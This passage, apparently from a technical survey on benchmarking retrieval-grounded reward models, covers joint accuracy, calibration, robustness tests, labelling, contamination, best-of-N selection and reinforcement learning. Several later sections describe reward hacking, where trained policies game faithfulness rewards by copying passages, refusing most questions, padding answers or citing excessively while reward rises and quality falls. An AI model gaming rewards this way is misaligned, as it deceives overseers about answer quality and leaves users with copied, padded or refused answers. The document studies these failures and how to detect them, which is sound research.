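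A context-blind scorer ranks the responses the same way in both contexts, so it gets exactly one context right in every item. Its single accuracy, which counts each context separately, is 50%, the same as guessing. Its joint accuracy, which counts an item only if both contexts are right, is 0%, lower than guessing would score. The benchmark should report both measures, because a single accuracy of 75% is compatible with a joint accuracy anywhere from 50% to 75%.

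The scores also show how strongly the context affects the ranking. Let A be the better answer in context c₁ and B the better answer in c₂, and let m₁ and m₂ be A's lead over B in each:

m₁ = s(c₁, q, A) − s(c₁, q, B)

m₂ = s(c₂, q, A) − s(c₂, q, B)

context effect = (m₁ − m₂) / 2

default preference = (m₁ + m₂) / 2

The classifier gets both contexts right only if the context effect is larger than the absolute value of the default preference. Suppose the 30-day draft leads by 1.4 under the 30-day policy and by 0.6 under the 14-day policy. The context effect is 0.4 and the default preference is 1.0, so the policy moves the scores in the right direction but not far enough. A context-blind scorer would have a context effect of zero. Both models fail the item, but the classifier may only need more of the right training pairs.

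The closest precedent is PFaithBench, from *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*. It tests models that write answers by pairing sufficient and insufficient contexts. Gemma-4-31B answered correctly with 76.5% of the sufficient contexts and declined with 77.0% of the insufficient ones, but it did both on only 57.6% of the questions. The best of the 39 models did both on 64.4%. PFaithBench needs a language model to decide whether each output is correct, wrong or a refusal. A reward-model version could skip this step by supplying a correct answer and a refusal for the classifier to rank.

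The paper's training experiments also show why both contexts should come from the same source. In one run, Llama-3.1-8B trained on sufficient contexts from multi-hop questions, which require several facts, and insufficient contexts from single-hop ones. Afterwards, it declined 61.7% of the single-hop questions it could have answered, up from 6.0%, and attempted 63.4% of the multi-hop questions it should have declined. It had apparently learned to recognise the kind of question, and a test set with the same mismatch would reward this shortcut.

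Other benchmarks reverse preferences by changing something other than documents. For *RMGAP* (2026), a language model receives four answers in different styles and, for each one, writes a request that this answer suits best, without naming the style. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests personalised reward models, whose context is a set of the user's earlier choices. It reverses some of those choices and measures the flip rate, which is how often an initially correct prediction changes. Joint accuracy is the accuracy in the original context multiplied by the flip rate, so a model with 80% accuracy and a flip rate of 45% has a joint accuracy of 36%.

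Removing the context is a useful check on the benchmark. When Pitis and colleagues removed the stated criterion from their reversal pairs, nine models scored between 49% and 52%, about chance. Preference Bench, an earlier test with stated criteria, fails this check because the same models scored between 80% and 95% with the criteria removed.

### One cut-off for many contexts

A shop that wants to block unsupported answers needs a score that means the same thing for every passage. To test this, the benchmark pools single answers from many contexts, each labelled as supported or unsupported. Here are invented faithfulness scores for six of them:

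| Context | Supported answer | Unsupported answer |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop returns | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Phone returns | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Repairs | −0.6 | −1.4 |

The supported answer has the higher score in every context, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. But any single cut-off for all three contexts misclassifies at least two of the six answers. For example, a cut-off of 0.5 accepts the unsupported laptop answer and rejects the supported repair answer.

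The area under the ROC curve measures this problem without requiring a cut-off. The curve shows the shares of supported and unsupported answers that the shop would accept at each possible cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen supported answer scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, which may come from a different context. In the example, the supported answer scores higher in six of the nine combinations, so the area is 0.67. With 100 contexts spaced in the same way, the area would fall to 0.505, barely better than chance, while pairwise accuracy would stay at 100%.

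A shop may also want to read the score as a probability. The benchmark can use one set of contexts to fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities, and another set to test it. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the share of answers that are supported. Suppose the model gives 60 answers a probability of about 0.9, and 42 of them (70%) are supported. It gives another 40 a probability of about 0.2, and 10 of them (25%) are supported. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05. Weighted by the number of answers, the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

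A model can have low calibration error and still be useless as a filter. In the same data, 52 of the 100 answers are supported, so a model that gave every answer a probability of 0.52 would have no calibration error but could not distinguish supported answers from unsupported ones. Opposite errors can also cancel out in the overall figure, such as probabilities that are too high for laptops and too low for phones. The benchmark should therefore report calibration for each type of document as well as overall.

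How many answers a reward model selects for each prompt can matter more than its ranking errors within prompts. On HelpSteer, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared six reward models' selections with the best possible selection. Improving only the number of answers selected for each prompt could have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings within prompts could then have added only 0.04 to 0.06 points. These were helpfulness ratings, so the proportions may differ for faithfulness.

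This measurement should include contexts where every answer is supported and contexts where none is, because a deployed filter will encounter both and pairwise tests can't use either. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose among nine scorers by the quality of the answers each scorer selected, instead of by pairwise accuracy, the average rating on new prompts rose by 0.04 points. The gain disappeared when they excluded the 57 prompts whose answers all had the same rating.

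### Changes that should not affect the ranking

The robustness test changes one feature of an item at a time and keeps everything else fixed:

- Distractor passages: add passages that don't answer the question, some chosen at random and some from the search system's own results.
- Position: put the decisive passage first, in the middle and last among ten passages.
- Context length: repeat the item with about 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens of context.
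- Answer length: rewrite one answer to be longer or shorter with the same claims.

Varying the context length of the same item avoids a confound in existing results. Xu and colleagues found that, for answers averaging more than 256 tokens, six strong judges got 58% of pairs right in both orders with the shortest contexts and 21% with the longest. But typical context length differs across the benchmark's splits, so the judges may have faced harder criteria as well as longer documents.

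Benchmarks need to report joint accuracy alongside the share of rankings that change, because a scorer that ignores context will never change its ranking when passages are added. Rewriting an answer may also change its claim, even when the edit is meant to be neutral. Chen and colleagues dropped both of their length edits because three annotators disagreed too often about whether the edits had changed the claim. The annotators agreed almost perfectly about edits to formatting and word order.

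Every result should appear next to two simple baselines. The length-only baseline always picks the longer answer or always the shorter one, whichever does better on development data. The answer-only baseline is a classifier trained and tested without the context. Both should take the two answers together as input, because some clues appear only in comparison. Chen and colleagues used only surface features of both answers and correctly predicted 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test sets.

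Attempts to control length can also introduce a bias toward shorter answers. RewardBench required the better answer to be no longer than the worse one in some pairs, and Chen and colleagues found that the shorter answer was then correct in 59.7% of pairs. The swapped-context items avoid this problem because each answer is correct in exactly one of the two contexts.

### Human labels and disagreement

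How an answer was made isn't enough to determine its label. Chen and colleagues intended 288 edits to change how much a claim said, but a majority of their three annotators, who didn't know which version had been edited, agreed with the intended direction for only 246. If the researchers had based the labels on their own instructions, about 15% would have been doubtful.

Annotators should judge one criterion at a time, which research recommends to limit halo effects. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows this advice with language-model judges. For a completeness pair, annotators would identify which answer leaves out an essential fact, then judge in separate questions whether the answers are equally faithful and equally concise. The benchmark's developers should discard the pair if the answers differ on a second criterion.

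Some disagreement comes from unclear instructions. The instructions didn't say whether adding a descriptive phrase changes a claim, and one of the three annotators thought it did in 32 of 46 sentences, while the other two almost never thought so. Annotators would probably also disagree about whether the 10% fee is essential for a customer who asks only how long she has. A pilot round can find such gaps, and the benchmark's designers can then clarify the rule and relabel the pairs.

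When annotators disagree about a pair despite clear instructions, that pair belongs in a separate set, with every vote recorded. Discarding all such pairs would leave an easy test. The main results can use the pairs on which annotators agree.

Wrong labels pull scores towards 50%. If a classifier is right on 80% of pairs, 10% of the labels are wrong, and the classifier's errors are independent of the labeling errors, its measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. A perfect classifier would score 90% on the same labels. Another annotator's score on the test gives a realistic ceiling. Pitis and colleagues tested people on 100 examples of each of two kinds of context, and people agreed with the labels on 97% and 95% of them.

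### Keeping training data out of the test

The simplest leak occurs when training and test pairs share a document. The 244 conciseness pairs for summaries in ContextualJudgeBench use only 117 contexts, so a random split would put many of the same documents in both the training and test sets. Benchmark designers should split the data by document and by question before they write any answers. All versions of a swapped context must stay in the same split.

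Published test data can also end up in a model's training set. Malik and colleagues used new prompts from people for RewardBench 2, whereas most earlier benchmarks reused prompts from well-known tests. Benchmark designers can also keep part of the test set private and list the known training data of every model they score, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski do.

A model may already have learned the answer to a new question. All 39 models tested on PFaithBench, which takes its questions from public collections such as HotpotQA and SQuAD, sometimes gave the correct answer after the builders had removed it from the context. Questions about a fictional shop's policy are safer, because no model can have learned the shop's return period. Swapping contexts also limits the problem, because a memorised fact can help with only one of the two rankings.

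### How many pairs to collect

For an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 250 pairs, the size of each split in ContextualJudgeBench, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 5.4 points. Reducing that to 3 points takes about 800 pairs per criterion, so a benchmark with four criteria would need about 3,200. When two postgraduate students checked PFaithBench's rewritten contexts, 762 of 1,000 single-hop examples and 791 of 1,000 counterfactual ones passed. At the lower pass rate, 3,200 usable pairs would take about 4,200 drafts.

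Comparing two classifiers on the same pairs gives a more precise result than comparing their separate margins of error. Suppose only the first classifier is right on 12% of pairs and only the second is right on 7%, a difference of 5 points. With 250 pairs, the margin of error on that difference is about 5.4 points, so the second classifier might be just as good. With 800 pairs, the margin is 3 points, and the difference is clear.

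The formula is valid only for independent pairs, and pairs that share a document are not independent. Benchmark designers can use one pair per document or calculate the margin by resampling whole documents. The formula is also unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a classifier gets none of 250 swapped-context items right, it gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which Franzone and colleagues use for their results, gives a range of 0% to 1.5%.

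### Adding answers that nobody edited

Single-criterion pairs are artificial. Real answers differ in several ways at once, and the mistakes a language model makes on request may not resemble those of a deployed assistant. A classifier could learn to spot the added words "for cleaning" and still miss subtler details that an assistant invents.

Franzone and colleagues built the pairs in their original data from answers as the models wrote them, without editing in mistakes. But a team that relies on natural mistakes can't control how many pairs test each criterion. About two-thirds of the 3,600 comparisons in the legal data were ties and produced no pair. A pair decided by completeness also might not isolate that criterion, because the legal labelling rule ignored conciseness.

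The benchmark therefore needs both kinds of data. The edited pairs can supply enough examples of each criterion to fill the separation table. A second set should contain unedited answers that several assistants wrote from the shop's real questions and search results. Annotators would label each answer on all four criteria and choose the better answer overall under the shop's written policy. The comparability test can also use these answers, since it needs labels on single answers.

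Benchmark designers should report results on the two sets separately. If a classifier does well on edited pairs and badly on natural ones, they can check whether it has learned to recognise the editing model's style, for example by having people write some of the faulty answers. If it does well only on the natural pairs, it may be relying on general quality, which the edited pairs hold fixed. The natural set should count for more when choosing between two classifiers because it is closer to the answers the shop will have to rank, though neither set measures whether a classifier improves the answers customers receive.

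## Testing the score in response selection and reinforcement learning

A benchmark tests a classifier on answers that were chosen without using its score. Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning use the score to favour answers that the classifier rates unusually high, including ones it overrates. A classifier with rare but large errors can therefore do well on fixed pairs and still select bad answers.

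### Choosing the best of N drafts

Suppose the shop's assistant writes eight drafts of the laptop answer and annotators rank them, which gives 28 pairs. Classifier X puts the best draft first but gets seven pairs among the other drafts wrong. Classifier Y puts the worst draft first, because that draft promises 60 days and a free label in a friendly tone. It ranks the other seven correctly, so it also gets seven pairs wrong. Both classifiers have a pairwise accuracy of 21/28 = 75%, but the customer gets the best draft from X and the worst from Y.

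A classifier's rare errors matter more when it chooses among more drafts. Suppose 2% of drafts contain an invented promise, and a classifier scores those drafts above all others but ranks every other pair correctly. Its pairwise accuracy is about 96%, because only about 4% of random pairs contain one draft with an invented promise and one without. But if a company sends the highest-scoring of N drafts, the customer receives an invented promise whenever at least one draft contains one. The probability of that is 1 − 0.98ᴺ, which is 15% for 8 drafts and 73% for 64.

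A best-of-N test would reveal this. For each question, the developer samples N drafts from the assistant that the shop will deploy and keeps the one with the highest score. Independent evaluators then grade that draft and a randomly chosen baseline draft against the passages. The evaluators should not see the scores or have supplied the classifier's training labels, because they could then share its errors. The developer repeats the test with larger values of N. If the average score keeps rising while the grades fall, the classifier is overrating some answers.

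The developer can grade a set of drafts once and reuse the grades for every classifier. Malik and colleagues did this for 113 reward models, using tasks that a program or a language model could grade. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven sets of tasks, and each reward model selected the answers it scored highest. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2, where they must pick the correct answer out of four, had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected. Scores on the benchmark's factuality questions predicted that quality best.

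Accuracy is therefore a good guide to selection in general, but the test covered mathematics, code, following instructions and recalling facts, with no contextual tasks such as answering from retrieved documents. The 113 models also differed widely in quality, so the correlation isn't enough to choose between two classifiers with similar scores.

### Accuracy is a weaker guide to reinforcement learning

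Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train the same assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. A version trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3.

The weakest reward models produced weaker assistants. But those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced assistants about as good as the DPO version, so a higher score within that range made little difference.

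The origin of the reward model mattered more. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the assistant or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. For this reason, some of the reward models that scored highest on the benchmark failed to improve the assistant. The researchers recommend copying the training recipe of a good reward model instead of using the finished model. For the shop, that would mean training a contextual classifier from the same base model as its assistant, although nobody has shown that the finding extends to contextual rewards.

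### When the reward rises and the answers get worse

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a common pattern called reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. Early in reinforcement learning, a higher reward usually means better answers. Later, the policy (the model being trained) learns to produce answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Its answers may become repetitive or overly cautious even though the reward keeps rising.

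Rentschler and Roberts saw this with grade-school mathematics questions, where they could check every answer. They used the model's own probability that an answer was correct as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with further training it fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Averaging the scores of four different evaluators didn't prevent the collapse, because the policy learned wording that most of them accepted.

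Showing the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the training questions largely prevented it. A shop could try the same with a small set of questions that people have answered using its policies, but the experiment doesn't show how many questions the shop would need.

Another common defence is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the policy's word probabilities move too far from those of the starting model. Miao and colleagues note that it reduces reward hacking but also limits what the policy can learn. The penalty can also conflict with the reward, as it did for Tan and colleagues. Their likelihood reward, which measures how much the documents raise an answer's probability, pushed probabilities up while the penalty held them in place. They tried four penalty strengths, and training collapsed within 20 steps each time.

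### A support detector as the reward

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, used a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck detector to reward long answers based on retrieved passages. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that the detector rated at least 50% likely to be supported.

They trained the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. GRPO compares only answers to the same question and context, so it would also work with a Bradley–Terry score whose zero point differs between questions and contexts.

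Copying is the easiest way to raise this reward. In a set of human-checked answers, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of the copied sentences. The table shows the results of training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the reward. Empty sentences are those that the detector accepts when given only the question, such as "You asked about returning a laptop." Exact match measures agreement with the reference answers.

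| Training | Reward | Exact match | Refusals | Words per answer | Words copied | Empty sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 45.5% | 6.1% | 73.5 | 38.8% | 21.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 27.6% | 0.0% | 13.7 | 72.8% | 18.1% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3% | 41.8% | 14.7% | 60.0 | 39.2% | 28.5% |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0% | 20.2% | 64.5% | 36.9 | 11.8% | 67.4% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 41.8% | 1.7% | 55.7 | 53.4% | 16.9% |

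Plain GRPO earned an almost perfect reward with 14-word answers that were mostly copied. The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. With the copying penalty, the policy refused almost two-thirds of the questions. Every version had a higher reward and a lower exact match than the original model.

The refusals in the copying-penalty run must have scored well, because even if every other answer had a perfect reward, they would have needed to average about 88% to bring the overall figure to 92.0%. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that MiniCheck usually scores a correct refusal below an invented answer. The 50% cut-off probably explains the difference. A refusal with a probability of 0.6 scores below an answer with 0.9 in a pairwise test, but this reward counts both as fully supported. Developers should therefore test the reward in the form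 that training will use, including any cut-off.

### How to detect each kind of exploitation

A policy can exploit a refusal score by refusing everything. Measuring the refusal rate separately for questions that the context can and can't answer shows whether this has happened. Across five sets of questions, Pham, Vu and colleagues found that GRPO with a KL penalty raised a 4-billion-parameter model's refusals from 5.3% to 43.9%. Their proposed method had the opposite effect, making models refuse less often even when the passages lacked the answer.

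They measured copying as the share of an answer's words that appear in runs of at least five words matching the passages exactly. Some copying is fine, since a shop may want its assistant to quote the return terms exactly, so evaluators should also check whether the copied text answers the question.

A policy could exploit citations in a similar way. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) trains a model to answer medical questions from retrieved evidence. It warns that a policy could retrieve too much and cite many sources for each claim, so that at least one is likely to support it. The paper limits retrieval to prevent this. Counting citations per claim would reveal the problem.

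A completeness score encourages padding. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim et al., 2026) studied policies rewarded for covering a list of required points. Their answers became more complete, but also longer, with more unnecessary or false content. On two medical test sets, these answers won only 10.6% and 22.1% of comparisons with the original model's answers. When the reward also required each part of an answer to be necessary and correct, coverage stayed about the same and the win rates rose to 68.0% and 74.1%.

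A policy can also pad its answers with true statements. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that a policy trained only for factual accuracy won 43.5% of comparisons with its starting model. Adding a reward for detail raised both measured accuracy and detail, but the win rate fell to 36.9% because the policy was adding general facts barely related to the question. A reward for accuracy and relevance gave a win rate of 54.4%. Comparing whole answers would show whether the shop's assistant recites correct but irrelevant return rules.

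The opposite fault is answering too briefly. An answer of just "14 days" gets a perfect score for conciseness and, if the reward is the share of supported claims, for faithfulness too. A reward that is 1 only if every claim is supported has the same weakness. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such a reward, with a separate penalty based on information density. A developer can detect answers that are too short by counting the essential facts they cover or the supported sentences they contain, instead of measuring only the share of claims that are supported.

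A developer can run these checks at regular intervals during training. Pham, Vu and colleagues flagged a policy if its rate of copying, empty sentences or refusals rose more than 3 percentage points above the original model's, or if its answers fell below 85% of the length of the original model's answers. A shop that wants shorter answers would need a different length limit.

### Training that improved faithfulness

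Pham, Vu and colleagues reward each sentence separately to stop the model from exploiting the detector. Suppose that in a three-sentence answer about a laptop, one sentence is copied from the policy, one repeats the question, and one explains the 10% fee in the model's own words. The detector accepts all three, so ordinary GRPO reinforces all of them if the answer's reward is above average. Their method, Authored-Sentence Credit, gives credit only to the third and compares each sentence's credit with that of every other sentence sampled for the question.

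Across 20 combinations of four models and five question sets, the share of the models' own sentences that lacked support fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported sentences rose by a median of 46%. Human annotators checked one model and found 24.8% of its sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% for the original.

Two language-model judges compared whole answers and rated the new ones about equal to the originals, with win rates of 51.0% and 49.1%. GRPO with a KL penalty had a higher average reward (92.7% versus 90.6%), but its answers won only about 43.5% of comparisons with the originals, so choosing the policy with the highest reward would have selected the worse one.

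A faithfulness reward can also apply to the reasoning before an answer. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) collected reasoning that models wrote from supplied documents, and had people label each step. About half of the examples with an unfaithful step still reached the correct answer, so rewarding only the final answer would reinforce many unfaithful steps.

They trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO, using two versions of the reward. The first is the word overlap (F1) between the final answer and the reference answer, with a penalty for a badly formatted response. The second adds the share of reasoning steps that a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model labels faithful. The faithfulness scores in the table come from two larger language models.

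| Policy | Reward | Logic questions, F1 | Multi-document questions, F1 | Faithful steps, Qwen judge | Faithful steps, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | No training | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7B | Answer only | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7B | Answer and steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4B | No training | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B | Answer only | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
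| 4B | Answer and steps | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| 8B | No training | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B | Answer only | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B | Answer and steps | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

With the answer-only reward, the smallest model's score on multi-document questions more than doubled, but its reasoning became less faithful. Adding the step reward improved both the score and faithfulness. The effect was weaker in the larger models. The answer-only reward slightly raised the 4-billion-parameter model's faithfulness, and the two larger models gained only 0.8 to 1.9 points with the combined reward.

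The faithfulness scores are also not fully independent of the reward. Three language models labelled the data used to train the step labeller, including the Qwen model that later judged the results and a model from the same Gemma family as the second judge. The policies may therefore have learned to produce steps that these models tend to favour, as well as to reason more faithfully. The improvement in F1 doesn't have this problem, because F1 is measured against reference answers. The results also leave out the number of steps, so they don't show whether a policy raised its share of faithful steps by adding easy ones.

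Tan and colleagues tested their likelihood reward on PRGB, a benchmark that uses placeholders to stop models from answering from memory. All the models had first learned from example answers. The table shows their accuracy after reinforcement learning with different rewards.

| Model | No reinforcement learning | Correctness reward | Likelihood reward | Both multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B, with written reasoning | 84.7% | 86.7% | 88.1% | 89.4% |
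| Qwen3, 8B, without | 74.1% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3, 30B, with written reasoning | 84.5% | 85.9% | 89.5% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3, 30B, without | 73.8% | 76.7% | 78.7% | 79.3% |

The likelihood reward beat the correctness reward in three of the four rows and tied in the other. The paper reports an advantage of over 3 points in every comparison, which these figures don't support. In a separate test, giving one trained model the documents raised its accuracy by 55.9 points. The gain was 42.9 points for a public Qwen3 model of the same size, but that model had different training. All of these results measure whether the answer is correct, so an assistant could score well while adding unsupported details such as a free return label.

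None of these three studies used a classifier trained on contextual preference pairs as the reward. Pham, Vu and colleagues used a support detector, Pham, Le and Luu used a model that labels reasoning steps, and Tan and colleagues used the policy's own probabilities. Coman and colleagues and Franzone and colleagues built reward models but didn't train an assistant with them. The three studies show that a contextual reward can improve an assistant or teach it to copy and refuse, but we can't tell from them which of these a RAGferee classifier would do.
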